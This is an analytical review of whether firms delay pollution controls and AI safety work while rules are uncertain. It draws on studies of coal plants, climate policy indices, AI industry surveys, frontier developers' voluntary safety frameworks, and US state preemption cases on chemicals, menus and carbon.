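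The effect is small. When the index rose by one standard deviation more than usual, a firm's share of all green patents grew by an extra 0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, depending on what else Wang controlled for. Simpler estimates also showed that later patents cited these patents more often, but estimates that used the instrument showed no clear increase in citations or economic value, so the additional patenting may not reflect much additional invention.

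A bigger weakness is that the index has only one national value per year. The data contain more than 6,000 observations of firms but only about 20 yearly changes in uncertainty, and anything else that changed in the same years could explain the result. Polarisation is also an imperfect instrument, since it may change the strictness firms expect of the next rule as well as how sure they are about it.

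Wang's other test avoids part of this problem by comparing firms with each other. In August 2018 the EPA proposed the Affordable Clean Energy rule to replace an earlier plan for limiting carbon dioxide from power plants, which the Supreme Court had suspended. The new rule set no numerical standard and left much of the detail to the states. DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, told investors that it was "not possible to determine" its potential impact. Wang compared firms that owned affected plants with other emitters before and after the proposal, and again found that firms facing uncertainty acted instead of waiting. Wang argues that research gives a firm the option to grow later, as Folta and O'Brien argued about entering new industries. But the proposal changed what the rule was likely to require as well as creating doubt about it, and one of the two later years in the comparison was 2020,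 when the pandemic may have affected power companies differently from other emitters.

An earlier working paper, *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions* (Wang, 2022), used the same index to study toxic chemicals released by 731 firms. When the index rose 10 percent, releases were about 5 percent lower the following year, and the reduction did not come from lower production. However, Wang found that the EPA inspected polluting plants more often when uncertainty was high, and that heavy polluters were more likely to receive penalties. The firms may have been reacting to stricter enforcement, which is Wang's explanation for why they did not wait.

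The theory in that working paper contains an error. Wang derives a threshold for buying pollution controls that falls as uncertainty rises, but solving the same equations correctly gives a threshold of the McDonald and Siegel type, which rises with uncertainty. Under the printed formula, a firm would buy the equipment even when it cost more than it was expected to save. The error does not affect the data, but the corrected model predicts delay, so it cannot explain the fall in emissions.

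German power companies also went ahead with some investments while the EU's carbon market made future costs hard to predict. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009), a case study covering 80 percent of the country's power generation industry, identified three motives for not postponing. Some companies wanted to secure resources ahead of competitors, some could combine the investment with assets they already had, and some were responding to social pressure. The study shows that companies do not always wait, but because it has no comparison group, it does not show whether the same companies would have invested more, or sooner, under settled rules.

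### Why do the results differ?

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing uncertainty with strictness. Newspapers write more about uncertain climate policy when governments are considering tougher rules, and a firm that expects a tougher rule has a reason to act. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*. They built a new index to replace the one Wang used and identified 146 events that made American climate policy more or less certain. Some events pointed to stricter policy and others to weaker, and they removed the part of the news coverage that reflected the change in strictness.

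After this correction, uncertainty reduces spending. A 50 percent rise in the index, roughly the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, lowers private investment by close to 2 percent. Listed firms also cut their research budgets, by 1.6 percent on average. *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior* (Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues, 2025) likewise found less research and fewer patents, particularly for clean technologies, and found that this effect was distinct from the effect of policy changes. That directly contradicts Wang's result on green patents. Other index studies also find lower investment, both in sensitive American industries (Palikhe, Schaur and Sims, 2024, *Environmental Policy Uncertainty*) and across 12 countries (Berestycki, Carattini and colleagues, *Measuring and assessing the effects of climate policy uncertainty*).

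These studies mostly measure all kinds of investment together, so they provide less evidence about pollution controls than Dorsey's does. A firm that cancels a new factory because climate policy is uncertain has not necessarily postponed a safeguard.

Dorsey's plants put off scrubbers and apparently bought cleaner coal, as one would expect if firms delay large purchases they cannot reverse but continue flexible or exploratory spending. Much of the other evidence does not fit this pattern. Gavriilidis and colleagues found that mining, oil, gas and utility companies invested more when policy became less certain but cut research sharply. They suggest that these companies were rushing to complete polluting projects before stricter rules arrived. In *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, Wang, Wurgler and Zhang (2023) studied firms in China that were uncertain how much subsidy they would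 get. To isolate this uncertainty, they used changes in the weather, which affect air pollution and, through it, how subsidies are allocated. Firms facing more uncertainty did less green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer research staff.

Even Wang's data on American polluters give the idea little support. As uncertainty rose, firms became slightly more likely to switch raw materials, which is fairly easy to reverse. The estimate for modifying equipment was negative but not statistically significant. But firms also became slightly less likely to improve operating practices such as maintenance schedules and record-keeping, which are among the cheapest and most flexible measures.

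It seems to matter more whether firms doubt that a rule will apply or are only unsure how strict it will be, though this also has exceptions.

| Study | What was in doubt | Spending | What firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsey | Whether the rule would apply | Scrubbers | Delayed |
| Fabrizio | Whether the rule would last | Renewable power plants | Built less |
| Chen | Whether support would continue | Wind farms | Built sooner |
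| Wang | Mainly how strict the rule would be | Research | Did more |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Future costs under a carbon market | Power generation | Did not always wait |
| Wang and colleagues | How much subsidy firms would get | Green research | Did less |

The pattern makes sense for measures that firms would buy only to comply. A scrubber is largely wasted if the rule never applies, but a company that knows some limit is coming will usually have a use for cleaner technology, however strict the limit is. Doubt about a rule's design differs from doubt about its strictness, because a rule that requires a different technology can make early work worthless. None of the studies in the table isolates doubt about design.

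The exceptions depend on what a company would lose by waiting. A wind developer who waited could miss the support. The Chinese firms were unsure about money they might need for the research. *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) found that financially constrained firms invest less in reducing pollution than other firms, and that policy uncertainty widens the gap.

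This way of sorting the studies is tentative because few of them set out to test it. In *Corporate investments and environmental regulation*, Rodriguez Lopez, Sakhel and Busch (2017) noted that earlier quantitative work had not distinguished between types of regulatory uncertainty. Basaglia and colleagues presented an earlier version of their research at CERE, a research centre for environmental economics. In that version, they split their index by whether policy might speed up or slow down, and found that the direction mattered.

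Dorsey's study deserves the most weight on delay because it compares similar plants in the same years and follows them after the uncertainty ended. Its main lesson is that a rule does much less to make firms act early when it might not apply.

### What carries over to AI safety work

Coal plants already had to pay to emit sulphur dioxide before the new rule took effect, so a plant that put off buying a scrubber had to buy permits or cleaner coal in the meantime. An AI developer that puts off a safety test often has no such expense, and may have no reason to adopt a cheaper substitute while it waits. Delay could therefore do more harm in AI even if it is no more common. The behaviour of the oil and gas companies also suggests that developers expecting limits on training might hurry to train models before the limits apply.

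Fabrizio compared state and regional demand and found that investors were less sensitive to one state's unreliability when they had other buyers. This is the most useful guide to which safety work is at risk, because it suggests that doubt about a rule matters less for work that would be useful under many different rules, or under none.

Most security spending is of this kind. A developer that protects its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft is protecting its own product, and almost any rule for frontier models would require similar protection. Certification is the exception because it ties the spending to one standard.

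Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, are a more mixed case. Software for running tests and skill in getting a model to show its full abilities are useful under any rule, but pass marks, reporting formats and contracts with a particular auditor may not be. Suppose a programme costs $10 million, including $3 million for a reporting format that the regulator has an even chance of rejecting. If a rule is certain to come and interest is 10 percent, then by the threshold worked out earlier, starting the whole programme a year early pays only if it brings the company about $2.3 million in benefits that year. Starting just the $7 million of general work requires only about $0.6 million. A company that says it cannot begin testing until the rules are final may be treating the whole programme as if it were as uncertain as the format.

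Staff who can design tests or investigate failures can move from work on one rule to work on another more easily than specialists in a single statute. But a developer short of money might still cut its safety team, even if those people could contribute later. The Chinese firms employed fewer researchers when their subsidies became uncertain.

Documentation includes both the most and the least reusable work. A compliance report written to fit a draft template may need rewriting when the template changes. The underlying records, such as test results, incident logs and the reasons for releasing a model, are useful under any rule and take little effort to keep. They are also hard to reconstruct later, so a company cannot reverse a decision to wait. The small decline in operating improvements among the polluters Wang studied suggests that firms may still neglect these records.

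If AI developers are delaying safety measures because regulation is uncertain, the delays should mostly affect certificates, auditor contracts and formal reports. A developer that also puts off basic security or fails to keep test records probably has another reason, even if it blames the unfinished rule.

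## Do AI companies delay safety work until rules are settled?

The coal plants that put off scrubbers were delaying equipment they would need only if a rule applied. Most of the research on whether AI companies behave in the same way concerns ordinary vendors and users of AI, such as a software firm that sells a hiring tool or a bank that buys one. These firms have customers who ask about safety, and often have compliance departments that have dealt with earlier laws. Frontier developers have published more promises about catastrophic risks, but researchers have studied their behaviour much less.

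### How staff use a coming rule to win a budget

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in companies try to make AI systems fair, safe and explainable. More than 120 of them mention that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams are short of people, model developers or product teams set the deadlines and budgets, and senior managers often resist when safety work would cost money or delay a launch.

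One argument that helps employees persuade their managers to support safety work is that a rule is coming and the company will need tests or records to sell in a regulated market. Deng and colleagues found that staff cite both laws that do not yet apply and existing ones, such as the EU's data protection law.

The models of waiting treat a company as a single decision-maker. In a real company, engineers, lawyers and product managers compete for money, and an expected rule can strengthen those who already wanted a safeguard. This argument applies best to companies with established legal and compliance departments, which already have senior managers' attention. Startups find it harder to support this kind of work at all.

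Deng and colleagues cite six studies published between 2020 and 2024 for the finding. They cover how AI practitioners assign ethical responsibility, fairness in personnel software, employees who promote ethics inside technology companies, fairness in software design, the expectations that shape responsible AI, and the new business of auditing AI for ethical problems. In the auditing study, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez found that companies were using internal audits more, often because of emerging rules. But the study of personnel software, by Park and colleagues, is one of several studies of regulated fields in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise to carry it out.

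None of the six compares a company's safety spending before and after a rule became likely. The wider literature has the same weakness. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Employees can tell an interviewer which argument persuaded a manager, but they can't say what the manager would have approved if no law had been expected.

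Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Studies published before 2023 often found that companies kept no records of how they had tested their systems for harm. In later studies, designated staff kept such records, and some companies had made this part of employees' performance targets. Companies may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, but other pressures were growing too. German practitioners interviewed by Habiba and colleagues said their formal requirements for explaining AI decisions came from legal obligations, customers' demands, risk management and internal policy.

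An expected rule may also lead companies to produce paperwork before safeguards. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and reviews that satisfy a regulator but change little. They cite research on American anti-discrimination law, where courts treated companies' procedures as evidence of diligence even when the underlying practices stayed the same. If AI companies behave like this, they could produce formal reports early, even though a change in the rule can easily make those reports useless. The option value of waiting would predict the opposite, but a company may still prefer reports because they are the easiest thing to show to outsiders.

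### What managers said they would do

The best-known experiment on expected AI rules predates ChatGPT. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than a thousand US managers and randomly assigned them different information about regulation. Some managers read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made large firms assess their own AI systems. Others read about their industry regulator's approach, how existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights apply to AI, or California's privacy law. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, a separate article by two of the researchers (Larsen and Lee, 2022), describes the design in more detail.

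Managers who read about the bill said they would use AI in about 16 percent fewer business processes. Reading about regulation also made managers more willing to spend on an AI strategy, but they planned to spend less on training employees to use AI and buying AI software. All four texts led managers to give more weight to safety and accidents. The texts had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI in the car industry, which Larsen and Lee attribute to the federal road safety regulator's generally positive attitude to self-driving vehicles.

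The managers therefore moved money from purchases and training to planning. This is consistent with the option value of waiting, since revising a plan costs less than replacing software. But they were mainly postponing the use of AI, not safeguards on AI they already used. For example, a hospital that delays a diagnostic system until it knows the rules doesn't need interim safeguards for that system.

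The experiment also measured intentions, and a manager who has just read about a law may overstate how much it matters. Two of the four texts described laws that already applied, so only part of the experiment concerned expected rules. The text about the bill comes closest to testing an expected rule, but the bill had been stalled in Congress since 2019. The experiment cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of regulation itself, because it did not compare a rule whose content managers knew with one whose content was still undecided.

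### When the EU moved its deadline

The EU provided a more realistic test when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring. In January 2026, when the postponement was only a proposal, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that it was already slowing companies' spending on compliance. This is the most direct report of a delay among ordinary AI firms. It doesn't show that safety work fell below what companies would have done without the Act, because some of the postponed spending may have been for paperwork that only the Act required.

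Many companies were not ready for the Act even before it was postponed. The law firm Littler (2025) surveyed more than 400 executives, lawyers and personnel managers across Europe, and 18 percent said their organisations were very prepared for the Act, while 20 percent said they were not prepared at all. Low preparedness in 2026 would therefore not be enough to show that the postponement caused it.

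Ethisphere (2026), a business ethics and compliance company, surveyed 134 organisations in June and July 2026, after EU negotiators had agreed on the delay. Only 2 percent named regulatory uncertainty as the obstacle to responsible AI adoption. Inaccurate answers and the exposure of confidential information were far more common concerns. However, the survey was about obstacles to the use of AI by ethics and compliance teams, not obstacles to preparing for a law. A team might adopt AI quickly because the deadline had moved and still tell Ethisphere that uncertainty was no obstacle.

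Ethisphere's other figures are more relevant to safety work. Of the organisations surveyed, 85 percent had a written AI policy, but only 32 percent monitored or audited the use of AI tools and 15 percent required staff to document work done with AI. Almost any version of the rule would require such records, so their absence is more likely due to neglect than to doubt about the rule's details.

American employers have been adopting AI policies without waiting for Congress. In 2026, 68 percent of those surveyed by Littler (2026) had a formal policy on AI at work. A year earlier, 38 percent had a specific policy on employees' use of AI and another 13 percent had guidelines. The wording of the question changed, so the true increase may be smaller. A policy on what employees may type into a chatbot is also much cheaper than an outside audit. In a client survey by the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson,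 reported in Global Legal Post's *Companies deploying AI without ‘understanding’ risks and legal impacts* (2026), 42 percent said their AI plans had not changed even though the legal situation had become more complex. Those companies could still have cut their plans to test AI.

None of these figures shows how many companies stopped preparing because the EU postponed the deadline. Researchers would have to ask the same companies, before and after the postponement, what they were spending on particular measures. It would also help to compare systems whose deadline moved with similar systems whose deadline did not.

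Customers are one reason a company might continue safety work before rules are settled. Sharma (2026), in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that many AI vendors outside Europe will first encounter the Act through a buyer's questionnaire. A bank that wants to renew a contract still has to satisfy its own risk department, whatever date the EU has chosen. Sharma, the founder of Move78 International, offers this as practical advice and gives no figures. Two studies from 2024 and 2025, reviewed by Deng and colleagues, support the general point. They found that work on explaining AI decisions gained backing inside companies once customers visibly asked for it.

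Customer demand raises b, the private benefit of acting now, which is compared with the threshold worked out earlier. If a safeguard costs 100 and helps a vendor keep a contract worth 60 in profit this year, the vendor should adopt it even if there is a 50% chance that the rule will later require a completely different design, because 60 exceeds the threshold of 54.5 in that case. If the customer would accept a signed statement without checking it, however, customer demand gives the vendor a reason to provide the statement but not to adopt the safeguard.

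### Why customers put less pressure on model developers

AI developers often sell access to their models to other firms, which deal with the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this arrangement affects spending on safety. The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. It then bargains with each firm over a fee, and the firms can add their own safety training before they compete for sales. One of Tsoy's examples is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice.

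Each agency's cost per sale is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents add to the cost, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the accident cost per sale. An agency with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals, so competition generally leads agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits.

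The developer may spend too little because it pays for the training but has to share the gains. Suppose extra training would cost the developer 100 and save each of five customers 30. The total saving is 150, so the training is worthwhile. But if bargaining lets the developer recover only half of the saving through higher fees, it would receive 75, less than the 100 it spent, so it does not do the training.

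Tsoy's model does not include expected regulation, and it covers everyday failures such as toxic answers, not catastrophes. A developer's incentive to address catastrophic risks is probably even weaker, because most of the people harmed would not be its customers or its customers' customers. The questionnaires that keep a hiring-software vendor working on its records may therefore do little to make a frontier developer test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

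### What frontier developers did before they had to

Several frontier developers published safety policies before any law required one. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These documents describe dangerous abilities a model might acquire, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place by the time one does.

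Later in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The commitments carried no penalties, and not every company met the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, had only a draft by the Paris summit.

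According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remained voluntary. The Paris deadline, new EU duties and California's SB 53 all came that year, so the number of frameworks doesn't show which of them influenced companies.

The EU asked companies to act before the AI Act applied. In September 2024 more than 100 companies signed the AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges organised by the European Commission. They promised to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, identify which of their systems would probably count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign, while Apple and Meta were not. The pledges were mostly inexpensive and would have been useful under almost any final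 version of the rules, so a company could keep them and still put off all its expensive work.

The European Commission published the general-purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply about three weeks later, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them about a year after publication. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to meet these mandatory duties. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and requires a written framework for assessing and reducing severe risks.

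Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, particularly on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act, so its refusal does not show that it delayed any safeguard. It may have preferred to meet the same duties another way.

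Most of the largest frontier developers signed the code within weeks of seeing its final text, which is the best evidence that developers act when they know what a rule will require. But the duties were about to begin, so the developers had a reason to sign then even if uncertainty had never delayed them. Several had also published frameworks well before the text existed, which suggests that they were not waiting for it.

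### Promises that depend on rivals

Some published frameworks let the company do less under certain conditions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

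Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

These clauses let a company weaken its safeguards because a careful company could lose business to a careless one while the public ended up little safer. None of them lets a company postpone a safeguard because a law is coming. A binding law would largely remove the reason for weakening safeguards, since it would apply to rivals too. The clauses therefore suggest that the absence of a law can weaken safety measures, which is a separate problem from companies delaying them until rules are settled.

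In February 2026, in the third version of its policy, Anthropic separated the steps it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take. It also dropped its commitment to hold back models unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. It explained that one company alone could not achieve some measures and that government action on AI safety had been slow.

In the terms used here, this was a weakening. If the expectation of a law had caused it, Anthropic should have become less willing to make promises as a federal safety law became more likely. Anthropic's own explanation suggests the opposite, that it made the change because government had done less than it expected. SB 53, which holds large developers to their published policies, may also have made Anthropic more cautious about what it promised. The law had taken effect in January, so the timing fits, but that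 alone does not show that it influenced the decision.

### Early compliance, influence or substitute?

Companies might take voluntary steps to prepare for a law, to shape or prevent one, or to create a permanent alternative to it. These motives predict somewhat different behaviour. A company that is only preparing would probably do little until it could see roughly what the law will require, and then do what is required. The AI Pact and the Code of Practice fit this pattern best, since both were built around the AI Act.

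A company that wants to influence the law should act before the text is fixed and make sure officials notice. The early frameworks fit this description, and both SB 53 and the Code of Practice later included the idea. But legislators may copy a practice that was never meant to influence them. The companies may also have written the frameworks because they were worried about their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those developers were responding to test results and might have done the same with no law in prospect.

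If companies regulate themselves to prevent a law, as in the theory of self-regulation, they should do less of it once a law becomes less likely. Anthropic's 2026 revision is consistent with this, but also with the company's stated concern about acting alone, and one company's decision is not enough to settle the question.

No study isolates the effect of an expected rule on frontier developers. Deng and colleagues list these companies among the subjects that still need research. The effect is hard to isolate partly because there are so few of these companies and most face the same laws in the same markets, so there is no obvious comparison group like Dorsey's coal plants outside the three states. The most useful evidence would be internal budgets and planning documents, particularly any showing that a company approved a safeguard and then suspended it until a named rule was final.

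The White House has now created a small test of whether companies delay safety work until rules are settled. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence." According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

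The companies have agreed to hire auditors before they know the standards. A company worried about wasted work could meet the December deadline with a short contract that leaves the scope of the audit open, then fill in the details in February. This would delay part of the work by a few weeks and do little harm. If a company limited its auditors to the minimum standards and dropped checks it had already planned, that would be more telling, because it would suggest that the Accord had replaced the company's own safety measures before any law did.

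## What happened when US states and cities waited for federal rules on chemicals, menus and carbon?

If a state legislates before the federal government does, federal law may later preempt the state's law. US states and cities have had to decide whether to take that risk with toxic chemicals, restaurant menus, greenhouse gases and personal data. They waited in some cases and not in others, and an expected federal rule explains only some of the waiting.

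### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976 and overhauled in 2016, is the main US law on chemicals in commerce. The 2016 amendments require the EPA to evaluate the chemicals most likely to be dangerous and to restrict any that pose an unreasonable risk. States may not impose new restrictions on a chemical for most of the time that the EPA is evaluating it, a rule known as *pause preemption*. Because Congress imposed this rule, it binds even a state that doubts the EPA will ever finish.

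Chemical manufacturers supported the amendments largely to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the amendments and later ran the EPA's chemicals office (Holland & Knight, *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations*, 2026).

Under the U.S. Code, the pause begins when the EPA defines the scope of an evaluation, meaning the uses and hazards it will study. It ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. The EPA has three years to publish after designating a chemical as high-priority, and it can extend this by six months. It is supposed to define the scope within the first six months, so a pause should last about two and a half to three years.

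The pause covers only restrictions on making, processing, selling or using a chemical, so a state can still require companies to monitor or report on it. States can also restrict uses that the EPA left out of its scope, and restrictions they adopted before the scope came out stay in force. The act also protects anything a state does under a law that was in effect on August 31, 2003. EDF's *What is Preempted and Not Preempted*, a 2016 guide by the Environmental Defense Fund, calls this an indirect way of preserving two laws, California's Proposition 65 on warning labels and a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. The EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* confirms that the protection extends to new regulations under those old laws and that the pause never applied to the first ten chemicals the EPA evaluated.

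A state can also apply for a waiver. The EPA must grant it if the state's restriction would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law, and the state's concern is based on peer-reviewed science. It must also grant one if the state enacted or formally proposed the restriction before the scope came out and within 18 months of the EPA starting to consider the chemical for priority. If the EPA does not decide within 110 days, the waiver takes effect automatically ten days later. Waivers are much harder to get once a final federal rule is in place, because the state must then show compelling conditions and the EPA may still refuse.

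Even with these waivers, EDF expected few states to act during the pause, because the EPA's final action would displace their restrictions a few years later. Suppose a state values the staff time and political effort needed to pass a restriction at 100, and the restriction itself at 40 a year while it is in force. The EPA has two years to issue a final rule after finding an unreasonable risk. A state that restricted the chemical on the day the evaluation came out would therefore gain about 80 before the federal rule replaced its own, less than the 100 it put in. If the EPA kept to its timetable, the state would do better to leave the chemical to the EPA.

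In December 2019, the EPA designated a second group of 20 chemicals for evaluation, including formaldehyde, several phthalates (which soften plastics) and the flame retardant TBBPA. It released the final scopes on September 4, 2020 (EPA, 2020). The evaluations were due in December 2022, or June 2023 with the extension, but Freedhoff, Karakitsos and colleagues (2025), in *TSCA Roundup*, report that the EPA missed the deadline for all 20. The pause had lasted between 27 and 33 months and ended before the EPA had finished any of the evaluations.

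States had some warning of this. In July 2022, Clark and Gotting told their law firm's clients in *Pause or Play* that the EPA did not intend to finish its evaluations within the time the act allowed. They pointed out that late evaluations would lengthen the time states are free to act, between the end of the pause and a final federal rule.

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported that the missed deadline had opened more than a dozen chemicals to state regulation. By then the pause had been over for nearly three years, possibly longer. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) shows that by mid-year the EPA had evaluated ten of the 20 chemicals and had still not proposed a rule for any of them. A court had ordered the agency to evaluate the other ten by December 31.

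According to Bloomberg Law, few states had used the opening. If the pause had been holding back many state laws, many should have passed soon after it ended. Perhaps few states wanted to regulate these chemicals. They may also have been waiting for the EPA's final rules, which would be a freeze in the ordinary sense, since no law stopped them from acting. In that case they misjudged how long they would wait. In the example above, a restriction passed in mid-2023 would have been worth 120 by mid-2026, with still no federal rule in sight.

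Some states seem to have felt constrained. ECOS's *Resolution 16-3 TSCA Reform Implementation* (2025), a statement by the association of state environment agencies, urged the EPA to grant waivers where states had clearly demonstrated a concern. A better test would compare the 20 chemicals with the first ten, which states could restrict throughout the EPA's evaluation. If the pause matters, states should have restricted more of the first ten than of the 20 during evaluation. The comparison would be imperfect because the first ten included asbestos and other notorious substances that states might have restricted anyway.

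New York and Washington State kept working on chemical restrictions during the pause. Clark and Gotting noted that by July 2022 New York had passed a ban on TBBPA in mattresses, furniture and electronic displays, even though the pause covered TBBPA. The ban was to start in January 2024, after the pause was due to end. That may have reduced the legal risk, but the act bars states from establishing restrictions during the pause as well as from enforcing them.

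Washington adopted limits on phthalates in vinyl flooring and on a class of flame retardants in indoor electronics on May 31, 2023. A 2019 state law had required the Department of Ecology to adopt rules by June 1, 2023, and the department had been drafting them since 2021, so the timing probably had little to do with the pause ending at about then. Manufacturers of cans objected to a separate part of the same rule, on bisphenols in can linings, because a federal agency already regulated them. The department's *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2023) replied that state law "does not direct us to wait for federal actions". The reply did not concern the pause, since bisphenols were not among the EPA's 20 chemicals, but it shows how a state deadline can keep officials working while a federal agency deliberates.

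The EPA's delays may also shorten the next pause. In December 2024 it designated five more chemicals, including vinyl chloride, so those evaluations are due in December 2027, or June 2028 with the extension. The final scopes were due in June 2025, but Beveridge & Diamond found that the EPA had published none of them a year later. States can restrict each chemical until its scope is published, so if a scope comes out at the end of 2026, the pause for that chemical will last 12 to 18 months at most.

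Freedhoff blames how the government has carried out the law, especially how little money it has provided, more than the preemption rules. The expiry date limited the damage. If the bar had lasted until the EPA finished, it would still have covered ten of the 20 chemicals in mid-2026.

### Menus

In December 2006 New York City's Board of Health adopted the first US rule requiring restaurants to list calories on their menus. It covered only restaurants that already published calorie figures voluntarily, so it penalised early disclosure, much as a baseline rule penalises early cuts in pollution. Wendy's stopped giving the figures to its New York customers. A federal judge struck the rule down in September 2007, and in January 2008 the city replaced it with one covering every chain with at least 15 outlets nationwide. The city began fining restaurants that July.

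California, Oregon, Massachusetts and others soon adopted rules of their own. Restaurant chains, which had fought New York's rule in court, came to prefer a single national standard, and Congress included one for chains with 20 or more outlets in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. States and cities could enforce only requirements identical to the federal ones on those chains. Congress left the details to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which finished them in December 2014 and gave chains a year to comply.

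In 2015 New York City rewrote its menu rule to match the federal one, extending it to convenience stores and grocers that sold prepared food and requiring menus to state how many calories an adult needs in a day. The city decided not to enforce the new version until the federal rule applied, which it expected that December.

The federal date then moved three times. The FDA first postponed it to December 2016. Congress then barred enforcement until a year after the FDA published guidance, which moved the date to May 5, 2017. A few days before that deadline, the FDA postponed it again, to May 7, 2018. Each delay was roughly a year or less, so the city could reasonably conclude each time that enforcing early was not worth a lawsuit. It might have decided otherwise in 2015 if it had known the wait would total 29 months.

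The city stopped waiting after the third postponement, and on May 18, 2017, Mayor Bill de Blasio announced that inspectors would start enforcing the new rule within days and that fines would begin in August. Trade groups for restaurants, convenience stores and grocers sued in July. The city's requirements matched the federal ones, but the trade groups argued that a rule enforced in 2017 was not identical to a federal rule that required nothing until 2018. The Justice Department supported them. The city settled in August and agreed to wait for the federal date in 2018, when the national rule took effect.

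This is the clearest freeze among these cases. The city had a finished text, named the rule it was waiting for, and tried to act within two weeks of learning that it would have to wait another year. No local election or budget crisis explains that sequence. From August 2017, however, the legal threat was enough to explain the delay, regardless of what the city expected about the federal rule.

The freeze had relatively little effect in New York, because chain restaurants there had posted calorie counts since 2008 and only the extension to shops and the new wording had to wait. It mattered more in states that had not yet started enforcing their rules. Massachusetts had planned to begin in November 2010, but the Affordable Care Act made it unclear whether it could, and the national rule only began to apply seven and a half years later. Congress had wanted to spread an idea that cities and states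 had tried first. But it displaced their rules before the FDA had written its own, which may have delayed calorie counts in the places that were about to require them.

### Carbon

Several groups of states tried to limit greenhouse gases before Congress did, using cap and trade, in which a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within that limit. In December 2005, seven north-eastern states agreed to create the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which covers power plants. Ten states belonged to it by the time its limit took effect in January 2009. In February 2007, five western governors launched a broader scheme, the Western Climate Initiative, which was to cover most of the economy. It grew to include seven US states and four Canadian provinces, which planned to start trading in January 2012. Six midwestern states signed a similar agreement in November 2007.

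On June 26, 2009, the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have created a national cap-and-trade scheme and barred states from enforcing their own caps from 2012 to 2017. Companies could have exchanged state permits for federal ones, which made it less risky to buy state permits early. The Senate never voted on the bill, and in July 2010 its leaders gave up on passing a national cap.

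The western states had a strong reason to wait for Congress, because the bill would have suspended their caps in the month trading was due to begin. The north-eastern scheme would have run for three years before the suspension. In 2009, bills to set up cap and trade failed in Washington and Oregon, and the midwestern states never carried out their accord.

Most of the western states quit the Western Climate Initiative after the Senate gave up on a climate bill, instead of resuming work on carbon trading, which suggests they had not been waiting for Congress. Arizona had already withdrawn from the trading plan in February 2010, when its governor, Jan Brewer, cited the cost to a weak economy. In November 2011, 16 months after the Senate gave up, Arizona formally left the initiative along with Montana, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah and Washington. California, the only US state left, began its own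 scheme in January 2013 and linked it with Quebec's a year later.

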